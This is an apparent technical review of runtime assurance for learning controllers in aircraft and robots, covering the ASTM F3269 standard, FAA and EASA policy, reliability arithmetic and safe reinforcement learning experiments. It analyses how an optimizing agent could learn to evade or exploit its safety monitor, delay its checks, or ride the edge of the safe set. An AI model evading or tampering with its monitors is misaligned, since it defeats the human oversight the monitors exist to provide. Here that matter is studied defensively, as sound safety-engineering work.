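The complex function chooses the route, so a written prohibition does not keep the drone away from the lake. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, but does not specify how. If the complex function is an optimizing agent and a shorter route crosses the water, the monitor has to enforce the edge of the covered region as one of its limits. It would have to act while the drone was still high enough to fly home.

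### Assurance levels and a learning autopilot

Aviation developers assign each function a design assurance level from A to E according to the worst effect of its failure, from catastrophic (A) to none (E). Nagarajan and colleagues say that the assured components in a runtime-assurance system must meet the level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an autopilot's failure could destroy the aircraft, its monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function all need level A. The saving comes from not having to develop the autopilot itself to that level. The published standard instead requires the assured components to meet the level set in the larger system's specification, and recommends deriving that level from the hazard that would follow if the complex function failed.

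The rule makes sense when the worst thing a component can do is perform its own task badly. Software that suggests a cruising altitude gets a low level because a bad suggestion does little harm to an attentive pilot. But if the same software could reach other systems on the aircraft, the harm from a bad suggestion would be a poor measure of the harm the software could do.

One of the standard's appendices applies the architecture to an autopilot based on machine learning. Mike Vukas of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed the example, which Nagarajan and colleagues summarize. The autopilot learns to fly better during flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor hands control to a recovery function. As a further backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke. The example is meant to show how small-aircraft owners might get safety-enhancing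 equipment that certification costs would otherwise rule out.

In the standard's first appendix, on ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the unassured function, which is the reverse of the pilot's role here. ASTM remarks that a licence is a form of pedigree but does not fully cover the ways humans fail. A designer who counts the pilot as a last recovery function therefore has to allow for the pilot failing too. Nagarajan and colleagues do not discuss what the autopilot might learn from being overridden.

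ASTM also presents the architecture as a way to make upgrades cheaper, because developers can revise the complex function during and after the initial certification with minimal changes to the certification. A learning autopilot nearly requires this, since every flight may change the controller slightly. As with Simplex, this works only if the new version cannot affect the assured components in ways the old one could not.

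### What protects the assured components

Sections 5.4.5 to 5.9.3 of F3269-21 contain 32 numbered requirements. Several of them limit what the complex function can do to the components that guard it:

- The input manager must condition all unassured data and check all data for consistency.
- The monitor must take its inputs from the input manager, and the recovery function may accept only assured data.
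- The switch may accept a choice of source only from the monitor.
- Only the function that the monitor has selected may supply the switch's output.
- The designer must ensure that failures of the assured components "are detected and handled".

These rules apply regardless of why the complex function misbehaves. A compliant switch would ignore a message from the complex function asking to be put in control, whether the message resulted from a programming error or from a trained policy that had learned to send it for some advantage.

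All but the last of the rules, though, concern data that travels along the connections in ASTM's diagram. No requirement prevents the complex function from sharing a processor, memory or a power supply with the monitor. The closest provision is a best practice that designers should "leverage the concepts of partitioning and modularity", but ASTM reserves the word "shall" for requirements. Another best practice is to establish the resources and bandwidth that the components need, which doesn't make separation compulsory either. The scope clause excludes hardware and software integration, the stage at which engineers decide which programs share a computer, and tells designers to consider it separately.

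Nagarajan and colleagues state the aim more plainly than the standard does. They write that the designer should ensure that the assured components, above all the monitor, "are protected from corruption by any unassured data". Even this wording is about bad data, and does not obviously cover a complex function that uses up the monitor's processor time.

The rules for the switch have a similar limit. They guarantee that the switch's output has one source, but no requirement prohibits a second connection between the complex function and the aircraft. The 2017 edition came closer to prohibiting one, because it defined the switch as ensuring that only one function sends commands to the vehicle management system, the part of the aircraft that carries them out.

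None of the requirements mentions an attacker, tampering or a complex function that works against its monitor. ASTM describes the danger as misbehaviour that is "nondeterministic or unexpected", and its examples of bad data are out-of-range values, invalid message frames and parity errors. The word "security" appears in the main text only in the list of keywords. That list also includes reinforcement learning, so the committee evidently expected some complex functions to be trained agents.

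A manufacturer could therefore meet all 32 requirements of F3269 with a learning autopilot and its monitor on the same computer. In practice, the development standards for high-level components would make that difficult, and a sensible safety assessor would object. But F3269 only recommends the isolation that the Simplex guarantee needs, so that isolation would come from the development standards and the assessor.

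### How regulators treat runtime assurance

The 2017 edition anticipated that F3269 would become an acceptable means of showing compliance. FAA staff helped to revise it, but the agency's own plans remain cautious. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, lists runtime assurance as a research topic, and F3269 is not among the standards that the FAA names there for use or extension. The roadmap poses three questions about such a system:

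1. Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly?
2. If the secondary system can guarantee safe performance, why is it only the backup?
3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The second question is easy to answer. The safety controller usually does the job less well. The other two are hard because answering them requires evidence about the plant model and the recovery function, and the whole guarantee depends on both.

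The FAA also separates learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance, which is stricter than the easy upgrades ASTM envisions. The FAA gave methods for learning systems a lower priority and expected them to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. The example autopilot in the ASTM standard's appendix is a learning system, so it is in the class furthest from approval.

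For now the FAA handles novel cases one at a time through issue papers, which record what evidence it and an applicant agree will count. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one for a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report funded by the US government, assessed runtime assurance among other ways of reducing risk and concluded that safety-critical uses still require significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes.

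The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general rules. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains.

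EASA's guidance concentrates on "learning assurance", its term for evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the agency is exploring runtime monitors, among other newer methods, as a way to show compliance. At first, EASA will accept only systems trained offline by supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only where the machine-learning parts are below levels A and B. This excludes most controllers that would count as optimizing agents, since they are usually trained by reinforcement learning.

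The first release of a joint US and European standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was due in mid-2026 and was to cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. F3269 would save a developer the most work at those two levels, where a mistake about the monitor would also do the most harm.

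## Faults, attackers and optimizing agents

ASTM's description of misbehaviour as "nondeterministic or unexpected" fits a programming error or a neural network that misreads an unfamiliar scene. A complex controller can also issue dangerous commands because an attacker has taken it over, or because those commands increase its return. The Simplex proof covers all of these cases as long as its six conditions hold, but some cases are more likely than others to break those conditions.

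Engineers already use runtime assurance on code from people they do not know. The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, lets outside users submit control programs through a website. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verifying every program beforehand would take far too long, so the operators treat each one as a black box and rely on a barrier-function filter to prevent collisions. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) describes a similar approach for third-party controllers in noisy plants. A supervisor estimates the probability that a command will lead to an unsafe state, and substitutes a safer command if the estimate exceeds a fixed limit. The calculation assumes that the noise consists of independent random draws, which is reasonable for gusts of wind but not for disturbances the controller can influence.

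### Three sources of misbehaviour

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), divides the risks of advanced AI partly by which party, if any, is an adversary. A mistake has no adversary, and the harm comes from the complexity of the world. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias that works like an instinct. A similar division suits Simplex, except that the human adversary takes over the controller instead of instructing it.

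A chance fault can do damage well beyond the task in which it occurs, for instance when a runaway program overwrites memory that the monitor is using. But it is not aimed at the monitor's weak points, so how often it occurs in realistic tests is a fair guide to how often it will occur in service. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce risks of this kind drastically.

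Security researchers describe an attacker by three resources: knowledge of the system, the data the attacker can read, and the signals the attacker can change. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) expresses the attacker's behaviour as

a = g(K, I),

where *K* is what the attacker knows beforehand, *I* is the sensor and actuator data available so far, *a* is the interference at that moment and *g* is the attacker's policy. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, report that researchers commonly assume the worst about *K*. The attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector that raises the alarm and the exact threshold at which it does so. A stealthy attack is then one that never pushes the detector's reading above the threshold.

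Attacks have no natural failure rate, so researchers instead judge an attack more likely if it requires compromising fewer components. Some attackers target the safety layer itself. In 2017, the TRITON malware struck the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Hobbs and colleagues warn that adding runtime assurance can give attackers more targets.

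A trained agent's policy has the same form as the attacker's. Its weights take the place of *K*, the latest readings are *I*, and the output is a command. But the agent's designers have already connected it to the sensors and the switch, and perhaps installed it on the monitor's computer, so it does not have to break in. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider".

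The agent can learn to evade the monitor without aiming at harm. The patrol drone is scored on waypoints and time, so an override affects its score only through the delay it causes. Training favours evading the monitor if that saves time, and not otherwise. The agent usually starts with no information about the monitor, but it can gain some through training.

### Why reliability figures need independence

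If all six conditions held, the monitor would never miss a dangerous command. Nobody can be certain that they hold, so a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) may have to include a probability that the monitor fails.

Take some illustrative figures. A complex controller misbehaves 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and in tests the monitor misses one dangerous command in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ an hour, the level that commercial aviation demands for catastrophic failures. But this assumes that the controller's misbehaviour is no more likely to fall into the monitor's blind spots than the test cases were. The correct formula is

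rate of harm = rate of misbehaviour × probability of a miss, given misbehaviour.

The table keeps the rate of misbehaviour at 10⁻⁴ an hour and varies the other factor.

| Misbehaviours that the monitor misses | Rate of harm per hour | Average time between harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| All | 10⁻⁴ | 14 months |

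Every row can have the same monitor, with the same blind spots, and differ only in where the controller's errors fall.

Errors can fall in a monitor's blind spots even when nothing is searching for those spots. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that two safety channels that each fail once in a thousand demands do not generally make a system that fails once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so one that defeats the first channel is more likely than average to defeat the second. The probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance term, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both.

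Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a similar effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, saved it at five stages and ran each version through 2,400 test scenarios. A separate monitor detected obstacles with laser scans and applied the brakes. In default traffic, it prevented 76 percent of the crashes that the second version would have caused, but only 57 percent of the crashes that the fifth would have caused. The network had learned to handle many situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor.

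With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both did. Across all traffic levels, assuming that the monitor's success rate stayed constant would have led to underestimating the accident rate by 39 percent. The simulated car was crude (even the best version crashed about once in three kilometres without the monitor), and Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers only as proof that the effect exists. The monitor played no part in training, so the network cannot have learned anything about it.

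A very simple monitor offers a partial way out. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel that fails on a given demand with probability p_A, alongside a channel so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The idea came from the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a hard-wired backup. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Even if an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does,

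P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The probability that the simple channel is flawed can be multiplied by the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, because perfection is a property of the whole channel. Learning that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere does not change the probability that the complex channel will fail on that demand. Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller.

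An optimizing agent can invalidate that step. If it trains against a flawed monitor, and exploiting the flaw raises its return, it will tend to misbehave because the flaw exists. In the extreme case it misbehaves whenever the monitor is imperfect, and the bound rises from p_A × p_B to p_B. With illustrative values of 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻⁴ for p_B, the bound rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. It cannot rise further if p_B covers every way the six conditions might fail. Work on proving the monitor correct therefore remains useful against an optimizer, but evidence that the agent seldom misbehaved in testing may be useless.

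Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for faults common to both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because doubts about such faults never quite disappear. These doubts are hard to dismiss when the monitor is itself a trained model. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), a paper from the company that builds the automation system of that name, warns that a second model used to judge the first often shares its training lineage and blind spots.

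### What search does to rare weaknesses

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down near Learmonth in Western Australia, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers. Its flight computers used an algorithm to process data on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The algorithm was generally very effective, but it could not handle several spikes, 1.2 seconds apart, from one sensor unit. According to *In-flight upset*, a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), this is the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

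That flaw came to light by chance after 28 million flight hours. A developer could simulate as many hours in twelve days by running 1,000 aircraft at 100 times normal speed, but the flaw would appear only if the simulation included both the real flight software and the sensor fault.

The same arithmetic applies to a flaw in a monitor. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that an agent comes across the flaw once in a million decisions. The chance of meeting it at least once in *n* decisions is

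1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

The chance of triggering the flaw at least once is 1 percent over 10,000 ordinary decisions, so a test of that length would probably miss it. Over 5 million training steps, the chance is 99 percent. A chance fault that triggered the flaw once would be no more likely to trigger it again, but an agent that gained from the flaw during training would tend to return to it.

The agent can return to the flaw quickly. If each rewarded encounter doubled the frequency of encounters, the first would take a million steps on average, the second another 500,000, the third another 250,000 and so on. These waits total less than 2 million steps, after which the agent would exploit the flaw in almost every decision.

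In real training, successive decisions resemble one another, so 5 million steps may explore far less than 5 million independent draws would, and a single lucky run may have no lasting effect on the policy. Whether the agent learns to use a flaw depends mostly on the reward. If the flaw leads straight to a crash and the reward formula penalizes crashes, training will steer the agent away from it. The worrying flaws are those that let the agent earn reward by doing something the monitor should have stopped. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents learn to use them.

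A planning agent can search for command sequences without training. If its model of the plant reproduces a flaw in the monitor, and the sequence that exploits the flaw scores best, the agent will select that sequence at the first opportunity.

Engineers can also search for flaws before the system enters service. In their approach to misuse, Shah and colleagues give a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real adversary might put in much more effort than the team does. For an optimizing agent, the miss rate from such a search is a better guide than the miss rate from random tests.

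### Four levels of agent

How far all this applies to a particular controller depends on how its behaviour can come to depend on the monitor. There are four levels:

1. The agent is unaware of the monitor. It trained without one, and its inputs carry no sign of one. Terrosi and colleagues' driving network is an example. Independence can still fail at this level, but only by accident.
2. The agent trained with the monitor present. Overrides changed its return, so training fitted the policy to the monitor, even if nothing inside the agent represents the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues call such training shielded learning, and describe the best way to include the monitor as an open research question.
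3. The agent holds a model of the monitor. It can predict an override in a situation it has never met. A planner whose simulation includes the switching rule is at this level, and so is a general-purpose model that has read the monitor's documentation.
4. The agent can act on the monitor. It can change the monitor's code, delay its checks, corrupt its data or bypass its switch.

A simple policy can be at a higher level than a far more capable agent, because the levels do not measure intelligence. If the simple policy shares a processor with the monitor, it might learn that certain computations delay the checks, which puts it at level 4 even if it has no model of what it is delaying. The more capable agent may stay at level 3 if it runs on separate hardware.

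A control engineer could object that most learned controllers are narrow and never get past level 2. A network that balances a walking robot receives joint angles and outputs motor commands, and it cannot read a manual or edit a file. Some designers keep their controllers narrow on purpose. Grosvenor and colleagues use many narrow specialists, and confine language models to translating operators' intentions and helping people review evidence. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that foundation models (large general-purpose models) should assist with perception and planning but not directly control the machine. They also put a Simplex layer around the learned controller.

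The objection holds for a controller that receives only measurements of the plant, does not plan with a model of the monitor, and runs on hardware from which it cannot reach the monitor. If its weights also stay fixed in service, learning cannot raise its level. But such a controller may still be at level 2, where the search calculation applies in full, because trial and error can produce behavior that exploits a flaw even if the controller has no model of the flaw.

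The objection is weaker for newer designs. Zheng and colleagues report that autonomous vehicles and drones increasingly incorporate foundation models. They propose keeping these models away from direct control, but their proposal is a research agenda, not a description of what manufacturers do. Even a model that only plans affects safety, since it chooses where the machine goes. If it also has information about the monitor, the system as a whole is at level 3, even when the network that drives the motors is at level 1. A designer who relies on the objection therefore has to examine all the software that shapes the commands reaching the switch, and do so again after every upgrade, although Simplex was supposed to allow upgrades without a new safety argument.

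## Controllers that operate at the edge of the safe set

An agent can use up a safety margin without finding any flaw in the monitor. If a safety limit reduces the reward an agent can get, the highest-reward behaviour that the monitor permits lies at the limit, and training or planning will push the agent towards it. A margin that is adequate when a controller comes near the limit once an hour may be far too small when the controller stays there.

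### The fastest permitted trip

Suppose the example car starts at rest 60 m from the line and must stop at the line in the shortest possible time. The fastest permitted trip is to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 5 seconds, which takes the car to 15 m/s over 37.5 m, and then to brake at 5 m/s² for 3 seconds over the remaining 22.5 m. The spare distance is zero during those 3 seconds, so the car spends three-eighths of the trip exactly on the boundary of the safe set.

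A car that begins to brake with distance to spare could have accelerated for a moment longer and arrived sooner. A driver who brakes at a comfortable 2.5 m/s² has 16 m to spare when the braking starts, but needs 9.4 seconds for the trip instead of 8. (With a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds, the fastest trip follows the trigger threshold, which lies slightly further from the line.)

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for limits on average cost, which let an agent break a rule occasionally as long as the expected total stays within a budget. If every policy with the highest unrestricted return exceeds the budget, the best permitted policy uses the whole budget.

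The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose the budget is 10 near misses per 1,000 trips, and a cautious policy has 5 near misses and an average return of 100. A reckless policy has 45 near misses and a return of 140. Running the reckless policy on one trip in eight, chosen at random, and the cautious policy on the rest gives 10 near misses and a return of 105. The cautious policy was not the best one permitted, and by the same argument, neither is any other policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

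The result does not apply if the agent's best unrestricted behaviour is already within the limit, because the limit then does not reduce its reward. Where the limit does reduce reward, Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as waste. Their training method raises a policy's cost towards the limit when the policy is below it. On a standard navigation task, this method earned more reward than the methods they compared it with.

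Designers of monitors also favour letting the controller operate closer to the edge of the safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters by the set of states in which each leaves the controller alone, and treats a larger set as better. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the switching rule itself, rewarding it for keeping the unverified controller in charge. The learned rule often raised that controller's share of the time by more than 50 percent over simpler rules and stayed safe in their tests. The time to collision was small even in the safe runs, partly because the scenarios involved following a leader closely at speed.

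### Training inside a perfect filter

Engineers have long suspected that a filter which blocks unsafe actions must also hold back learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They call an action safe in a given state if every state it could lead to lies in the safe set. A perfect filter then has two properties:

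- It outputs a safe action whatever the agent proposes.
- It leaves every safe action unchanged.

The agent trains in a filtered decision process, which treats the filter as part of the environment. In state *x* the agent proposes an action *u*, the plant receives filter(x, u), and the agent collects the reward for the action that the plant carried out. The theorem has three parts:

1. The plant never leaves the safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm produces the proposals.
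2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy can achieve.

As training drives ε towards zero, the cost of the filter in performance also goes to zero. The proof of the third part compares two equations. Let V(x) be the highest return obtainable from state *x*, and let *x′* be the next state. In the filtered process,

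V(x) = max over all *u* of [r(x, filter(x, u)) + γ · average V(x′)].

For an agent that may choose only safe actions,

V(x) = max over safe *u* of [r(x, u) + γ · average V(x′)].

As *u* ranges over all actions, filter(x, u) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore over the same set of actions, so the equations are identical, and they have only one solution because γ is less than 1.

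The theorem applies to the policy combined with the filter, and the policy alone may be dangerous. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s with 40 m left, where the only safe action is full braking. The filter overrides any other proposal, so the agent gets the same motion and the same reward whether it proposes to accelerate or to brake. Training therefore doesn't reinforce braking over accelerating, and an agent can be optimal in the filtered process without ever learning to brake.

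Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-wheeled car with two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmarks. In one the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter, an implicit monitor, simulated whether a fallback policy could still stop the car safely after the proposed action. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two training methods without a filter.

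Agents trained with either filter matched or beat the final return of unfiltered agents. Agents with the simulating filter also trained much faster on the circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed kept drawing unfiltered agents towards the wall, whereas the shortest path to the goal often missed the pillars anyway.

The strict assumptions are that every training run starts in the safe set, the plant and the reward formula stay the same, and a perfect filter exists and never changes. Fixing the filter also means that the agent can influence it only by proposing actions. If the agent could alter the filter, the two equations would no longer match.

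Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that agents trained with a filter that caps the probability of harm can earn close to optimal reward, provided that the designer knows the safety-relevant part of the plant's behaviour. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots. With perfect filters, strategies that neither player could improve on in the filtered game also cannot be improved on in the original game, as long as both players keep to safe actions. The paper leaves guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

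The filter is often a neural network. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train such a filter alongside the agent in *FAITH*, so the filter changes between policy updates. They note that the theorem gives no guarantee for the controller they deploy. Their simulated humanoid robot still reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent when walking near a protected region, and kept 97 percent of the return it earned without the filter.

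### How constant exposure erodes a margin

A monitor that checks a car's position 36,000 times an hour might place its threshold 2 m inside the true edge of the safe set, because its estimate of the distance to the edge has a standard error of 1 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a car that appears to be at the threshold is past the edge 2.3 percent of the time.

| Share of time at the threshold | Checks at the threshold per hour | Checks with the car past the edge, per hour |
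|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 36 | 0.8 |
| 60 percent | 21,600 | 491 |

The second controller is exposed to the monitor's errors 600 times as often as the first, although both have the same monitor, sensors and margin. Successive errors are correlated, so bad checks would cluster, but the ratio would not change. A failure rate measured with the first controller would therefore be far too low for the second.

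Some errors are constant. If worn brakes deliver 4.8 m/s² instead of 5, the driver who brakes gently will never notice, but the car on the fastest permitted trip will cross the line at 3 m/s every time until someone corrects the model.

Lasting errors also affect which behaviour the agent learns. Suppose the agent can choose among ten routes, and the spare distance on the monitor's map is wrong by a fixed amount for each route, again with a standard error of 1 m. The chance that the monitor is more than 2 m too lenient is 2.3 percent on a particular route, 21 percent on at least one of the ten, and 90 percent on at least one of a hundred. Because a lenient monitor lets the car go faster, training for speed will tend to select such a route, even without any tampering with the monitor's estimates.

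Errors can also make an optimizer too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) gave a planning agent imperfect information in a simulated task with an obstacle and a workspace boundary. When the distances to the limits were noisy, the planner stopped short of its goal because it avoided regions that were safe. Random noise may block more paths than it opens, since a path has to pass the check at every point. When the distances were exact but the planner's model of motion had the speed wrong by 80 percent, it planned a safe path but broke the limits in three of five runs. The more dangerous error was therefore in the plant model, which is the first of the six conditions.

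### Chattering between controllers

A controller at the threshold can also cause chattering. Suppose the car must stay below a speed limit of 20 m/s and the complex controller always commands full acceleration. At 19.8 m/s, another 0.1 seconds of acceleration would take the car to 20.1 m/s, so the safety controller brakes and the speed drops to 19.3 m/s. The complex controller then regains control, and two cycles later the car reaches 19.9 m/s and the safety controller takes over again. The safety controller steps in three times every 0.8 seconds, and the acceleration repeatedly switches between +3 and −5 m/s².

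This controller chatters because its commands do not account for the limit. Oh et al. cite earlier studies in which controllers that did not account for their filter kept issuing unsafe commands in this way. Jäger et al. describe another cause that can affect any controller near the boundary, in which small fluctuations in the state switch the safety constraint on and off. The resulting jerky commands reduce performance and wear out the actuators.

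Minimum dwell times and a smaller region for handing control back slow the switching between the controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which applies barrier functions to the experimental VISTA F-16, avoids abrupt switching. Its filter blends the two controllers' commands, giving the backup controller more weight as the aircraft approaches the boundary. The drawback is that the filter alters commands earlier than necessary.

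Training with the monitor present can remove chattering too. The car in the example averages 19.65 m/s, so an agent rewarded for speed would do better to hold exactly 20 m/s. The overrides would then stop, but the car would always be at the limit. A drop in overrides is therefore weak evidence that an agent is staying well below the limit.

### Agents that come to depend on the override

An agent that never has to learn safe behaviour may fail when its filter is missing. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each combination of settings. One task was to balance a pendulum. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, in two and three dimensions respectively, under a speed limit that tightened as the craft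 approached its target.

The study compared five training configurations:

1. no override and no safety penalty;
2. no override, but a penalty for breaking a limit;
3. an override without a penalty;
4. an override with a penalty whenever it intervened;
5. an override whose substitute actions went into the training data as if the agent had chosen them.

Hamilton and colleagues then evaluated every agent with the override on and with it off. The results below are for docking agents that trained with an override and learned through PPO, a common algorithm that updates a policy from its own recent actions.

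| Task and type of override | Penalty for intervention | Steps with intervention | Success, override on | Success, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, implicit Simplex | No | 28% | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D, implicit Simplex | Yes | 18% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2D, explicit Simplex | No | 69% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2D, explicit Simplex | Yes | 0.2% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2D, explicit minimal correction | No | 88% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
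| 2D, explicit minimal correction | Yes | 39% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 3D, implicit Simplex | No | 39% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D, implicit Simplex | Yes | under 0.001% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the override, that the random seed partly determines which ones do, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely. In 3D docking, the penalized agents did not need the override.

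In the set of runs where success fell from 0.92 to 0.34, agents trained with neither an override nor a penalty also did much better with the override on (0.73) than off (0.27). These agents could not have learned to depend on the override, because they never trained with it. Part of the drop therefore reflects how much an override helps any agent that has no reason to respect the speed limit.

Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the override for safety. Without the override, the unpenalized agents with explicit Simplex docked almost as often, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps.

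The pendulum results fit the argument about boundaries. An agent gets the most reward when the pendulum is upright, far from its safety limit, and PPO agents trained with an override, with or without a penalty, kept it upright just as well with the override off. The exception was the fifth configuration, whose agents had learned from corrections they never had to produce themselves. They lasted the full 200 steps with the override and an average of 65 without it.

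Four years later, Wu and colleagues did the opposite and added a filter to agents that had trained without one. Two simulated four-legged robots played a game in which each tried to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In the symmetric version, adding the filter raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points. But win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, and strong opponents could still beat the agents easily because the agents kept proposing unsafe actions. In a version with separate attackers and defenders, the filter cut one method's win rate from 68 to 46 percent.

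Agents trained with the filter in place won 76.5 percent of their symmetric games and avoided violations in 90 percent. They committed violations in the other 10 percent, so a learned filter can still fail under pressure from an opponent.

Both experiments support the theorem's requirement that the filter be the same in training and in service. So even if engineers prove an upgraded monitor correct, the agent may perform badly with it until they retrain the agent.

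### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is a wider margin. In the earlier example, moving the threshold from 2 m to about 4 m inside the edge would cancel the 600-fold increase in exposure, because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. Real errors may have fatter tails, so 4 m may not be enough, and it would not protect against a lasting error of 5 m. The agent will also move to the new threshold, so a wider margin makes each moment there less dangerous but does not reduce the time the agent spends there. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) recommends tightening the limits in this way when a learned barrier function may contain errors.

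A wider margin also rules out useful behaviour, and some monitors are already stricter than necessary. Miller and colleagues construct a plant in which the unverified controller is always safe but passes through a state from which the safety controller could not recover. A monitor based on the recoverable set never lets the unverified controller run. Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive filter available. This is good advice for a perfect filter, but it removes the margin that would absorb an imperfect filter's errors.

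Penalizing interventions changes the agent's behaviour directly. With explicit Simplex in 2D docking, the penalty reduced interventions from 242 in 349 steps to about one in 710 steps, and the agents took twice as long to dock. Covering the average starting distance of 125 m at exactly the speed limit would take roughly 310 steps, so the unpenalized agents flew close to the limit and the penalized ones averaged less than half of it. With implicit Simplex, the safety controller still intervened on 18 percent of steps under the same kind of penalty. Hamilton and colleagues did not test the effect of the penalty's size.

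Penalties can begin before the agent reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty as the policy approaches the boundary. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses one that grows progressively, partly because training tends to become unstable near the boundary. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small penalty can permit violations, while a large one can make the policy too conservative. A penalty for intervention also gives the agent a reason to avoid being overridden, which it can do in ways other than driving more safely.

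*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a filter early in training and gradually removing it as the agent's own policy becomes safe. This would expose any dependence on the filter before the agent is deployed, but the agent would make its remaining mistakes without protection, so this should be done in a simulator.

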